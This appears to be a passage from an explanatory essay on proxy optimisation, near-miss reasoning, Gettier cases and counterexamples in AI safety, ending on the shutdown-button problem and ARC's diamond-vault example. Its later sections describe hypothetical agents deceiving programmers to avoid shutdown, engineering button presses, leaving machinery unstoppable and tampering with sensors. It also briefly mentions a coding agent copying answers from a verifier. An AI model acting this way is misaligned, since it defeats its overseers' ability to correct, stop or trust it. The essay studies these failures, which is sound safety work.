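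They illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they reward only revenue and engagement quality. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose the site starts with 1 for each rewarded attribute and 7 for each of the others, a total of 16, and that no attribute can go below zero. (These starting values and the lower limit are invented.) As the site shifts resources to the rewarded attributes, it can reach 5 for all four, a total of 20. But the proxy score keeps rising until revenue and engagement quality are each 7.07 and the other two are zero. The total is then 14.1, less than at the start.

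Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition under which optimising any incomplete proxy can push true utility below any level, provided the omitted attributes can fall far enough. Roughly, the resource limits must prevent any attribute from rising or falling without bound while true utility stays above a fixed level. This is a form of compactness.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth objects to both halves of that result. Neth points out that the omitted attributes may not have far to fall, in which case the theorem does not show that anything gets worse. In his example, people value happiness and beauty equally but reward only happiness. If they start with 2 of each, full optimisation leaves them with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, so the total rises from 4 to about 4.25. If they start with 3 of each, the same process lowers the total from 6 to about 4.25.

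Neth also shows that the condition excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad outcomes can get. That is odd, because proxies can fail even if the worst possible outcome is only moderately bad.

He proposes two replacements. Under Minimal Balance, the best achievable states all have at least one omitted attribute above its minimum. Fully optimising the proxy then cannot lead to the best outcome, though it may still improve on the starting point. Under Actual Balance, some omitted attribute is now above its minimum, and every achievable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present state. Fully optimising the proxy must then make things worse than they are now.

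Actual Balance is much easier than compactness to apply to a real criterion. A university department that rewards the number of papers (another of Neth's examples) can ask whether any quantity of completely insignificant papers would be better than what it publishes now. If not, it must at some point stop pushing for more papers.

The condition is sufficient for harm but not necessary. In the website example, a site with no diversity but plenty of everything else could reach a total of 17.3, above the starting total of 16, and the same is true if well-being is zero instead. Actual Balance therefore fails, but optimising the proxy still ends at 14.1 because it reduces both diversity and well-being to zero. Neth's results also cover only where optimisation ends, not how soon the decline begins, which is usually what people using a criterion most need to know.

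### How often large errors occur

When a score contains random errors, the result of selecting on it depends on how common very large errors are. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang model a score as the sum of a true value and an independent error, and examine the cases with the highest scores.

Suppose the value is always between 0 and 1, and a case scores 50. The error must be between 49 and 50. If errors follow a power law, so that large ones become rarer only gradually, an error of 49 is hardly more likely than one of 50. The score therefore gives almost no information about the value, which is about 0.5 on average, as it would be for a case picked at random. Cases that score only a little above 1 have higher values on average, so selecting for much higher scores lowers the average value.

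If errors are exponentially distributed, errors of 49 and 50 differ in likelihood by the same factor as errors of 1 and 2. A score of 50 is then as informative as a score of 2, and the expected value levels off. If errors are normally distributed, large errors become rare so quickly that a higher score continues to indicate a higher value.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove versions of all three results. They call it a weak Goodhart's law when further selection is useless and a strong one when it does harm. By their rule of thumb for power-law errors, if the score's correlation with the value is 0.99, selecting fewer than about the top 14% can be counterproductive, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is an approximation for small errors, and the proof behind it assumes that the value has an upper limit. These figures are therefore not general safety limits,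 but they do show that even a very high correlation may not be enough.

If errors are independent of the value, strong selection can at worst bring the expected value back to the ordinary average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case where the largest errors are most common among the worst cases. Selecting on the score can then favour those cases, and the expected value can fall without limit.

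### Stopping early

If the true value rises before it falls, the obvious remedy is to stop optimizing before the fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for when to stop. The rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward, in the same space of action frequencies that Skalse and colleagues use.

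Training starts by moving in the proxy's direction, where the proxy reward rises most steeply. Eventually it reaches the edge of what any policy can do and has to turn and continue along the edge. At an angle φ to the proxy's direction, each unit of movement brings only cos φ times the steepest gain. Once φ is greater than 90° − θ, the true reward's direction might be more than 90° from the direction of movement, in which case the true reward would be falling. Since cos(90° − θ) = sin θ, the rule is to stop when the gain per unit of movement drops below sin θ times the steepest gain. If θ is 30°, training stops when the gain drops below half the steepest gain.

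Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in thousands of simulations with small artificial environments, and it prevented a decline in the true reward every time. But it also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Without the rule, the true reward dropped in only 19.3% of the experiments, so much of that loss came from guarding against declines that would never have happened. If someone underestimates the angle θ, the rule no longer guarantees that the true reward won't decline.

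Neth's less demanding suggestion is to optimise until things start getting worse, then stop and look for a better proxy. This doesn't require knowing the angle, but people must notice which way the true value is moving. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the common precaution of penalising movement away from the original model had much the same effect as stopping early. It did not improve the best gold score available at a given distance from that model.

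Developers can also pause to collect new judgements and train a new proxy before going on. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their reinforcement-learning curve. If training covers a distance d in k equal stages, each with a new proxy but the same coefficients, the final gold score is

k·(d/k)·(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The gain over a single stage is βd log k, so each added stage adds less than the one before. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the stages become very short. They did not test whether the coefficients stay the same from one stage to the next.

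*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that a proxy that is only slightly wrong can do more than slight damage. In its example, an agent can reach a terminal goal worth a large reward M, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The agent can also reach an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a means to the terminal one. Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives M/20 for each step spent at the instrumental goal. If the agent could reach the terminal goal only once in 100 steps, say, its reward from doing so would average M/100 per step. Staying at the instrumental goal gives five times as much, so the agent stays there and never reaches the terminal goal.

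The agent can benefit from an error of one-twentieth at every step, so even a small error can add up. Anyone checking a reward for errors should therefore consider both how large each one is and how often a system could benefit from it.

### Why many proxies survive

There are fairly good reasons not to worry too much about selection. In about four-fifths of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the true reward never dropped, however hard they optimised the proxy. Skalse and colleagues cite an earlier study in which researchers deliberately built flawed proxies for nine settings, and optimisation led to reward hacking in only five. Skalse and colleagues also wrote in 2022 that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice, with some care. The theorems show that failure is possible, or that it must come eventually, but real selection is finite and may stop long before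 the true reward declines.

Some incomplete proxies are harmless no matter how strongly we select on them. Neth gives an example with two attributes, where a unit of one is worth twice as much as a unit of the other and takes the same resources to produce. A proxy that rewards only the more valuable attribute ignores the other, which people also care about, but maximising it leads to the best achievable outcome because every trade-off it encourages is worth making.

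This evidence has limits. Karwowski and colleagues drew their environments and rewards at random, so 19.3% is not an estimate for proxies that people actually use. Today's AI systems are far more capable than those of 2022 and can find high-scoring cases that earlier systems would have missed.

A proxy keeps working under selection mainly when it is easier to raise the score by increasing the property it stands for than by increasing the error. This is usually the case when errors are normally distributed, because large errors are then very rare, but not when errors follow a power law. A website's proxy fails once the loss of diversity and well-being from raising revenue further outweighs the added revenue, and a test suite fails as a proxy when wrong programs that pass are easier to write than correct ones.

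Ordinary data rarely show how much selection a criterion can bear, because they contain few cases with extreme scores. Two criteria can each have a correlation of 0.99 with the property they stand in for in everyday use, but as selection gets stronger, one can keep yielding better cases while the other starts to yield worse ones. To tell them apart, someone has to examine high-scoring cases individually, or build cases that ought to fail and see whether they pass.

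## What a near-miss case shows and what it cannot show

Winston's MIT doctoral thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970), describes a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from a few scenes built from toy blocks. It used scenes that were almost arches to learn which features an arch must have. Someone looking for a gap in a test or definition can use the same reasoning.

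### How the program learned what an arch is

The program turned each scene into a description of the blocks and the relations between them. The first scene had two upright blocks with a third lying across them, so its description recorded that each upright supported the top block. One example could not show which parts of the description mattered.

As Winston explains in his lecture *Learning*, the teacher next shows the same blocks with the top one no longer resting on the uprights, and labels this as not an arch. The new description differs from the old one only in lacking the support relations, so the program makes them a requirement for an arch. The teacher then puts the top block back, pushes the uprights together and again labels the result as not an arch. This time the only difference is that the uprights touch, so the program adds a rule that they must not. Winston calls the first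 change "require link" and the second "forbid link", names he borrowed from a colleague.

Further examples of arches relax the requirements that near misses tighten. An arch with a red top shows that the top need not be white. *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky and Papert, 1971) describes a program that was shown an arch with a wedge on top instead of a brick. The program searched its existing classes for the smallest one that contained both shapes, which was "prism", and then allowed any prism as the top. A pyramid on top would have made it broaden the class to "object".

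A near miss supports the same kind of inference as a controlled experiment. If one scene is an arch, another is not, and they differ in only one relation, then being an arch depends on that relation, at least when everything else is the same as in those two scenes.

Young, Plotkin and Linz, in *Analysis of an Extended Concept-Learning Task*, describe this kind of learning with two bounds. The lower bound covers the cases the learner has already inferred to be examples, so falling within it is sufficient for being an example. The upper bound limits how general the concept can be, so falling within it is necessary. Examples move only the lower bound, and non-examples move only the upper one. A near miss can therefore reveal a necessary condition, but no number of near misses shows that the conditions found so far are sufficient.

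### Why the two cases should differ in one respect

If the teacher had made both changes at once, showing a non-arch in which the uprights touch and the top block lies on the floor, the learner could not tell whether an arch is spoiled only by touching uprights, only by missing support, by either one, or only by both together. To settle this, the teacher would have to show one scene in which the only change is that the uprights touch and another in which the only change is that the support is missing. These are the two near misses from Winston's lesson.

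*A Survey of Induction Algorithms for Machine Learning* (Porter, 1983) explains that this is why Winston's program accepted only near misses as negative examples. Positive examples could differ from the current description in any number of ways, because each difference only loosened a condition.

*Learning concepts from sketches via analogical generalization and near-misses* (McLure, Friedman and Forbus, 2010) describes a later program that worked without this restriction. It searched its memory for similar pairs instead of relying on a teacher to supply them. One pair consisted of an arch with a wedge on top and a non-arch with a brick on top and touching uprights. The program treated every difference as important, so it added the condition that an arch must have a wedge on top. It dropped this condition only when it combined the first arch with a second arch, which had a brick on top.

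A good case and a bad case that differ in many ways can still lead to a near miss. If we turn the good case into the bad one by making the changes one at a time, the property must disappear at some step, and the cases just before and after that step differ in only one respect. With eight differences, we can find the step in three judgements. We make four of the changes, check whether the property is still there, and then repeat the check within the half where it disappeared. This finds only one condition, though there may be others, and it works only if the cases in between make sense.

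### A criterion for sorting

Winston's program started without a criterion and used near misses to build one. Someone who already has a criterion can also use near misses to find what it leaves out.

Take a routine that should sort a list of numbers from smallest to largest. An obvious check is that the output is in ascending order, meaning that no number is smaller than the one before it. Given [2,1,1], a correct routine returns [1,1,2]. A faulty one that drops repeated numbers returns [1,2], which is also in ascending order, so it passes. The output is a near miss, since it lacks only a second 1. (An empty list would pass too, as systems that do nothing pass many checks.)

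The natural fix is to also require the output to have the same length and the same set of values as the input. This catches [1,2], which is too short. But another faulty routine might drop the repeats and then fill the empty places with the largest number, which gives [1,2,2]. That list passes all three conditions, since it is in ascending order and has the same length and set of values as the input. It is still wrong because the input has two 1s and one 2.

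Both repairs were attempts to require that the output be a rearrangement of the input, with each number occurring as many times in one as in the other. The table compares the conditions for the input [2,1,1].

| Output | Ascending | Same length | Same set of values | Rearranges the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1,1,2], which is correct | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| [1,2] | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| [1,2,2] | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
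| [1,1,1] | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| [2,1,1], the input unchanged | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With this condition in place, the requirements about length and values are redundant, because any rearrangement meets both. Ascending order is still needed, as the last row shows. Together the two remaining conditions allow only the correct output for each input, with the smallest number first, the next smallest second, and so on.

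That guarantee applies to lists of plain numbers. If the routine sorts customers by age, two customers aged 40 can appear in either order. If someone needs them to stay in their original order, the criterion is missing another condition. The guarantee also covers only the outputs that someone checks. A routine can sort [2,1,1] correctly and fail on a longer list, which is one reason software testers run their test suites on mutants.

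### Turning a near pass into a false pass

The list [1,2,2] could have come from altering a near pass, without a lucky guess about how a routine might go wrong. Under the repaired criterion, [1,2] fails only on length, since it is in ascending order and has the right set of values. Adding a second 2 gives it the right length, so it passes, but the output is still incorrect.

This works as a general recipe for finding false passes:

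1. Find or build a case that lacks the property and fails exactly one condition of the criterion.
2. Change the case so that it meets that condition, in a way that does not also give it the property.
3. Apply the criterion again and see whether the case passes.

The second step needs care. Adding another 1 at the start of [1,2] would also have fixed the length, but would have given the correct output, [1,1,2]. Adding a 0 would have fixed the length but broken the condition about values. We would learn little about the criterion from that attempt, since a different addition does pass.

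If every way of meeting the last condition also produces the property, the criterion may be sound. For sorting, we can prove that it is, because any ascending list that rearranges the input is the correct output. Usually we have no such proof, and failing to find a counterexample may only mean that nobody has thought of the right change.

A near miss and a near pass can lead to the same case. Changing one number in the correct output [1,1,2] can give [1,2,2], and so can adding one number to the rejected output [1,2]. Trying both helps. Starting from a good case requires an idea of what might destroy the property, but a list of the criterion's conditions is enough to start from a rejected one.

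### Gettier cases

Philosophers have used a recipe of this form against definitions of knowledge. By the traditional definition, a person knows something if they believe it, it is true, and they are justified in believing it, for example by good evidence. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier described cases that meet all three conditions but do not seem to be knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*, almost all epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) agreed that he had refuted the definition.

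*The Inescapability of Gettier Problems* (Zagzebski, 1994) gives a procedure for constructing such cases. It starts with a belief that is justified but false, then adds luck that makes it true without affecting the justification.

In one of her examples, Mary looks into her living room in somewhat dim light, sees a man in her husband's usual chair, and believes he is her husband. Her eyesight is good enough to recognise her husband in this light, and she has done so many times. But the man is her husband's brother, who she has strong reason to think is in Australia. Her belief is justified but false. Truth is the only condition of the definition that it fails, which makes it a near pass in the terms used here.

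Now suppose that her husband is in the room after all, sitting on the other side where she cannot see him. Her evidence is the same as before, but her belief is now true, which was the one condition the near pass failed. All three conditions now hold, but this is a false pass. She doesn't know that her husband is there, because what she saw has nothing to do with him.

Zagzebski designed this example to test Alvin Plantinga's theory, which replaces justification with "warrant". Roughly, a belief has warrant if a person's faculties produce it while working properly, in a suitable environment, according to a design aimed at truth. Plantinga had thought that in Gettier cases the situation fails in some minor way to match that design. But Mary's eyes work as well as they usually do, and nobody is trying to deceive her. If her belief lacked enough warrant for knowledge, so would a great many beliefs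 that we ordinarily count as knowledge.

### Why adding conditions does not help

Other philosophers added conditions instead of replacing one. A common proposal in the 1960s and 1970s was that the person must not be missing any evidence that would make them give up the belief. This excludes Mary, who would change her mind if she found out who was in the chair.

Zagzebski thinks this proposal faces a dilemma. A strict version of the condition rules out every false belief, because there is always some fact that would count against a false belief. A separate requirement that the belief be true then adds nothing. A weaker version allows some false beliefs, and the recipe can start from one of those.

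Zagzebski's example of the weaker version is a doctor who believes a patient has virus X. The patient has all the symptoms, which fit no other known virus, and a blood test shows very high levels of antibodies against X. But an unknown virus is causing the symptoms, and the antibodies are left over from an old infection because of a quirk in the patient's biochemistry. The doctor has made no mistake, none of her evidence is false, and no evidence within her reach counts significantly against her conclusion. Zagzebski then adds that the patient has just caught virus X, too recently for it to have affected the symptoms or the antibodies, so the doctor's belief is now true only by luck.

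Zagzebski concludes that no definition of knowledge as true belief plus a further condition is sufficient if that condition is even slightly independent of truth. A false belief can then satisfy the condition. Someone can change the facts of the case so that the belief is true for an unrelated reason, and it will meet the definition without being knowledge.

She describes three ways to respond. The first is to make the further condition guarantee truth, which few philosophers have supported. The second is to make the condition and truth almost entirely independent. Knowledge would then be largely a matter of luck, and Gettier cases could count as knowledge. The third is to accept that no condition of this kind will be enough and to include luck in the analysis.

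*Gettier Cases and Gettier-Style Epistemic Luck* (2015) replies that Zagzebski's recipe is neither necessary nor sufficient for producing Gettier cases, and that it misunderstands the luck they involve. If the recipe is not necessary, some Gettier cases arise in other ways, so the definitions face even more counterexamples. If it is not sufficient, some of the cases it produces are not Gettier cases, and Zagzebski can't assume that it will defeat every definition she has not tried. Neither claim saves the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, since one convincing counterexample is enough to refute it. Someone applying the recipe to a criterion should therefore treat the cases it produces as candidate counterexamples and judge each one separately.

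### What carries over to other criteria

A criterion that does not guarantee a property can trivially have false passes. Zagzebski's result is more interesting because the definitions of knowledge she examines already require the right outcome, truth, and still have false passes. Knowledge requires the right outcome to come about in the right way, and a belief can meet a condition on the outcome and a condition on the method without the two being connected.

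The same gap appears in a maths exam that gives full marks for choosing the right method and reaching the right answer, because a pupil can do both while making two slips that cancel out. It also appears when a coding agent copies correct answers from a verifier's files. Sorting is easier because the property concerns only the output, so conditions on the output can settle the question however the routine arrived at [1,1,2].

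A condition that guarantees the property is the ideal repair, but it may be hard to apply. Counting how often each number occurs is easy, but to apply a definition of justification that guarantees truth, people would have to establish that the belief is true, which is often what they wanted the criterion to help with.

The argument also shows that a criterion can fail, but not how often it does. When Mary looks into the living room and believes she sees her husband, she is almost always right. A criterion that fails only through an odd coincidence may still be usable, unless someone is selecting for such coincidences.

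### When the verdict is uncertain

Near-miss reasoning works only if we are more certain of the verdict on the property than of the criterion. If the two disagree and neither is clearly more reliable, the disagreement counts equally against both. For [1,2,2] the verdict is beyond doubt, because anyone can count the ones. Definitions in philosophy often have to be tested against less certain verdicts.

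In another well-known case that Zagzebski discusses, a driver passes through an area where the inhabitants have put up three fake barn fronts for every real barn. The driver happens to look at a real one and believes it is a barn. Zagzebski counts this as a true, justified belief that falls short of knowledge. But a reader who thinks the driver does know has no reason to change the definition.

Winston's program accepted its teacher's labels, and Porter lists correct labels among the assumptions of his survey. Even the label "arch" was open to dispute, since Winston admits that architects would call his example a post-and-lintel construction. If a teacher mistakenly labelled a red-topped arch as a non-arch, the program would forbid red tops and then reject good arches. In the scheme that Young and colleagues describe, a later example can expose such an error by pushing the lower bound past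 the upper one. The learner then has to backtrack, but if no such example appears, the mistake stays.

### Cases far from the known examples

Variants that change one feature of a good case are a small fraction of the possible cases. If cases differ in twenty yes-or-no features, there are more than a million possible combinations, and only twenty of them differ from a given good case in one feature. A criterion can give the right result for all twenty and fail on other cases, and strong selection tends to lead to cases outside the twenty.

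Changing one feature at a time can also hide a condition that depends on several features together. A table with five legs may stand whichever leg someone removes, so testing each leg separately can wrongly suggest that the legs don't matter.

It helps to start from several different good cases. A suspension bridge and a beam bridge may have to meet different conditions, so McLure and colleagues let their program keep separate groups of examples for a single concept, each with its own conditions. Winston's program could not do this because it had only one description for each concept.

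A near miss also can't help if nobody thinks of it. Minsky and Papert admit that the description their colleague's program learned is not quite an adult's idea of an arch, because it does not mention a passage or a hole. If a third block filled the space between the uprights, the structure would still fit the description, even though there would be no way through. None of the four scenes in the lesson tested whether an arch needs an opening.

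Whether two cases differ in "one respect" also depends on how people describe them. Taking the top off an arch removes two support relations, but Winston counts their loss as one difference. His descriptions left out what the blocks were made of, so two scenes that differed only in material would have had identical descriptions. If only one were an arch, the program could not have learned why.

### Repairs that are too narrow or too strict

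A near miss shows that a condition is missing, but not how general that condition should be. When the routine returned [1,2], requiring the output to be the same length as the input would have rejected it. So would a rule against returning [1,2], but that rule would be useless for any other input.

*Efficient Specialization of Relational Concepts* (VanLehn, 1989) addresses the general problem of narrowing a concept that is too broad because it matches a negative example. People usually want to narrow such a concept as little as possible, so VanLehn's algorithm looks for the smallest additions that exclude the negative example. It takes these additions from a description that still fits the known positive examples.

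In his illustration, the concept is "something red" and the negative example is a red block on top of a green block, which stands on a table. The concept excludes the example only when it requires the red thing to rest on the table. Adding only that the red thing rests on something, or only that there is a table, isn't enough, because both are true of the example. So even a single bad case may need a repair in two parts.

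Narrowing a criterion as little as possible makes it less likely to reject good cases but more likely to pass another bad one. For example, the smallest repair that excludes [1,2] still passes [1,2,2]. Someone who prefers small repairs should therefore expect to need several, and should use each new condition to construct the next near-miss case.

A near pass may also show that the criterion is too strict. The copied key that opened the door but lacked the maker's stamp was one example. Another would be a check that requires each number in a sorted list to be larger than the one before. It rejects [1,1,2], which is correctly sorted, so the right response is to loosen the condition. The recipe for making false passes therefore begins with a case that lacks the property. Someone who skips this step might mistake a good case for a bad one and add another condition to exclude it.

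McLure and colleagues tested their program on 44 sketches of arches, bridges, triangles and other figures, many of them deliberate lookalikes. When the program judged new sketches by similarity alone, it classified 79% correctly, with eight false passes and one false fail. With conditions learned from near misses, it classified 86% correctly, and false passes fell to two. But false fails rose to four because some of the learned conditions were too strict.

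## Testing a definition or proposal by counterexample

People test criteria they cannot run, such as a definition of a safe agent or a training objective for a system that does not exist yet, by describing a possible case that meets the criterion but lacks what the criterion is meant to capture. Gettier tested the definition of knowledge this way. AI safety researchers have done the same with many proposals, and some do so routinely.

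### The best-scoring case may be one nobody pictured

In a 2009 talk, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI system should aim to get better and better at compressing the data from its senses. Compressing data means finding patterns in it, so he expected this goal to lead to science and art. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, suggested in the discussion afterwards that the system would achieve this goal better by building a device that encrypts very regular data and later reveals the key.

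For example, a string of a million ones looks random once it is encrypted, and storing it then takes about a million digits. When the device reveals the key, the system can replace the whole string with the key and the note "a million ones". Each new key allows a huge gain in compression, but the system has learned nothing about the world.

Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, uses this story to define a general failure. Someone proposes that a system maximise U, while what they care about is V. Of the options they can think of, π₁ has the highest expected U, and it is also good by the standard of V. But the system searches a larger set of options, and this set contains an option π₀ with

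E[U | π₀] > E[U | π₁]

that is much worse by the standard of V. For Schmidhuber, π₁ was doing science and art, and π₀ was the encrypting device. Arbital suggests that people overlook such options because they naturally search for ones they would like. Someone testing a proposed goal should therefore forget V for a while and ask only what would score highest on U.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Edge instantiation*, makes the more specific claim that the best-scoring option tends to be an extreme one. His example is an early suggestion that AI systems should make people smile, with pictures of smiling faces to show the systems what a smile is. The goal doesn't specify a size, so the way to maximise the number of smiling faces is to make each one as small as possible, which results in an enormous number of molecule-sized smiley faces. The vagueness of "smiling face" is therefore only part of the problem,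 since an object picked at random from everything that fits the description might be fairly normal, but the top-scoring one would not be.

Making the goal less ambitious doesn't necessarily help. Suppose someone wants an agent to fill a cauldron, which takes four buckets of water. If the score rises with the amount of water, the agent floods the room. So the designer changes the score to 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 otherwise. Pouring in four buckets and stopping succeeds with probability 0.999. Building many copies of itself to keep refilling the cauldron, in case something goes wrong, succeeds with probability 0.9999. The second plan has the higher expected score, so the agent chooses it and floods the room again.

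The margin is only 0.0009, so subtracting 0.001 for a flood would be enough to reverse the choice. The score contains no such term because the designer did not think of floods. Nor does it help much to forbid the agent to move more than 50 kilograms, since it could build small machines to do the carrying. (Researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy.)

The designer could instead tell the agent to accept any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999. Flooding the room is then no better than pouring four buckets, but it is still acceptable. If another part of the agent ranks plans, for example by how little disk space they need, flooding may rank first.

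Yudkowsky presents edge instantiation as a hypothesis about advanced systems. A weak system may be unable to carry out the extreme option, so it can pursue the same goal and behave well throughout its tests. Describing a counterexample is therefore useful even when a system is already available to test.

### An agent that accepts shutdown

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. They studied a small part of this problem, an agent with a shutdown button. They tried to define such an agent, then looked for cases where their own best attempt failed.

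The agent has a utility function, which gives a number to each possible course of events, and it picks the action with the highest expected number. It takes an action a₁, observes whether someone has pressed the button, and takes a second action a₂. The programmers have written one utility function, U_N, for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into a function U that meets five requirements:

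1. If someone presses the button, U gives the agent an incentive to shut down.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent the press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. U gives it an incentive to build other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if someone does. Suppose normal operation has a utility of 10, shutting down has a utility of 0, and the chance of a press is 50%. The agent then expects 5. If it can prevent a press by deceiving the programmers, and loses 1 unit of utility by doing so, it expects 9, so it deceives them. Raising the utility of shutting down to 100 instead gives the agent an incentive to get someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming.

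Setting both values to 10 removes the incentive in this example. But the programmers rarely know in advance how much the agent will be able to achieve, and that amount changes over time. For example, an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown and then wins a lottery has something to lose from being shut down.

The philosopher Stuart Armstrong had suggested adjusting the values automatically. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person guarding an AI with a finger on a detonator. An AI that cares about being blown up will try to take control of the detonator or the person, so he looked for a way to make it indifferent to the explosion. Soares and colleagues adapted his method as follows:

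U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_N(a₁, o, a₂) if the observation o is that nobody pressed the button

U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if o is that someone did

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

The first term of f gives the agent the utility it would have expected without the press, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Adding f to the expected value of U_S after a press cancels the U_S terms and leaves E[U_N | no press; a₁], so the agent expects the same utility whether or not someone presses the button.

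This meets the first requirement, because f does not depend on a₂. Once someone has pressed the button, the best second action is the one that scores highest under U_S, which is to shut down. On one reading, the construction also meets the fifth requirement, since until the press the agent acts just like a U_N-maximiser that is sure no press will come. It also will not give up any U_N to make a press more or less likely. Two example agents show that the construction is still not safe, even though this indifference sounds like the second and third requirements.

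### The machinery and the coin

The first agent is about to start a construction project and has to write software for the heavy machinery. It can write software that stops the machines when someone presses the button, or software that ignores the button and takes slightly less effort to write. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Software | U_N if no press | U_S if press | f | U if press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
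| Stops on command | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Ignores the command | 100.1 | −1,000 | 1,100.1 | 100.1 |

U_S assigns runaway machinery a very low value, but f rises enough to offset this. The agent gains 0.1 in either case, so it writes the software that ignores the button. Soares and colleagues prove that it would do so no matter how small the saving or how great the disaster.

The agent itself still shuts down on command, so it would pass a test that checked only that. It fails the fourth requirement because nothing in U rewards it for keeping the rest of the system stoppable. This is hard to repair, because a true U_N-maximiser that expected no press would write the same software to save resources. The fourth and fifth requirements therefore conflict unless someone specifies how much U_N the agent should give up to keep the system stoppable. Requiring it to give up as much as necessary is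 a bad answer, since the agent might then spend most of its resources repeatedly checking that it can shut down.

The second agent is waiting for a coin toss. U_N is 10 for heads and 0 for tails, so if the agent only watches, its expected utility is 5. It can instead build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. Nobody else will press the button, so "no press" now guarantees heads, and E[U_N | no press; a₁] is 10. If the coin lands tails and the arm presses the button, f raises the agent's expected utility to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, which breaks the third requirement. If someone else had built an arm that pressed the button on heads, the agent would want to remove it, which breaks the second.

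A coin and an arm are harmless, but an agent that cannot reach its own button might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it has bad luck, so that people would press the button for it.

The proof that the agent won't give up any U_N to influence the button is correct. However, Soares and colleagues define manipulation as an action that changes the chance of a press *and* lowers U_N. Building the arm changes the chance of a press but, by the agent's calculation, brings a gain, so the definition doesn't cover it. They had warned that their definition was neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation, and the agent with the arm is a false pass that shows why this matters.

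Here the construction doesn't distinguish finding out that nobody pressed the button from preventing bad luck. Soares and colleagues suggested that the agent should reason about what its actions cause, instead of taking "no press" as evidence about the coin. They thought this failure might be fixable, but that the one with the machinery would be harder to fix.

### Later work on the shutdown problem

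Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes further attempts, one of which gives the two functions fixed weights, such as 0.75 for U_N if the button isn't pressed and 0.25 for U_S if it is, whatever the real chance of a press. The agent then gains nothing by changing that chance. But suppose an asteroid is 99% likely to hit the Earth. If the agent commits to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits, there is no impact in the worlds without a press, which have 75% of the weight. The agent then acts as if it had cut the chance of an impact to 25%. Similarly, it could buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and act as if it had a 75% chance of winning.

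Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed that the weight should match the real probability of a press, given the action the agent chooses. In the asteroid case, there may be no action for which the two match. If the agent assumes a 10% chance of a press, it commits to pressing the button when the asteroid hits, which makes the real chance 99%. If it assumes 99%, it does better to press when the asteroid misses, and the real chance becomes 1%. They therefore also had the agent treat the press as imposed from outside, so that it would see no point in linking the press to the asteroid. Arbital reports only a suspicion that this version might lead the agent to give the actual world a probability close to zero.

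Laurent Orseau and Armstrong found a more positive result for simple learning agents. Q-learning, a standard method, does not teach an agent to avoid interruptions, because it values each situation by the best action available there, and an interruption does not lower that value. Sarsa, a related method, learns from what actually happened and can therefore learn to avoid interruptions, but a small change corrects this. Both results assume that the agent cannot modify itself, so they do not address the fourth requirement.

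Thornley (2024) states the shutdown problem in three parts. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause the press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. This version is easier to work with than the five requirements, but it doesn't explicitly cover other agents. An agent that stops on command but leaves the machinery it built running would meet all three conditions, unless "shut down" covers everything the agent has built.

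One approach from 2025 is based on how long the agent operates instead of on indifference to the button. It would train agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length, so they neither prefer nor avoid an early end. Together with some other conditions, this implies that the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is.

The coin and the arm are an obvious test for this approach. Suppose the agent gives each run length a fixed weight, and a press ends the agent's operation early. The arm moves tails into the short runs and heads into the long ones. The agent gains nothing by building the arm if the weights are equal and the coin matters equally in short and long runs, but it does gain if the coin matters more in long runs. The proposal therefore needs to specify how utilities in runs of different lengths compare, or show that the agent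 would not exploit the difference.

### A vault, a diamond and two reporters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, made looking for counterexamples its main research method. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the method as a game between a builder, who proposes a way to train a system, and a breaker, who describes how it could fail.

Christiano and colleagues describe an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes a possible plan and predicts what the camera will show. The system then carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to human judges. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, so a plan might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera and still produce a perfect video. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering.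 Christiano and colleagues want to get this information out by adding a reporter, which shares the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

The builder's first proposal is to train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and to hope that it also answers honestly in harder ones. The breaker then describes two reporters:

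- The *direct translator* looks at what the predictor represents about the room and puts it into human terms.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the plan, and gives that as its answer.

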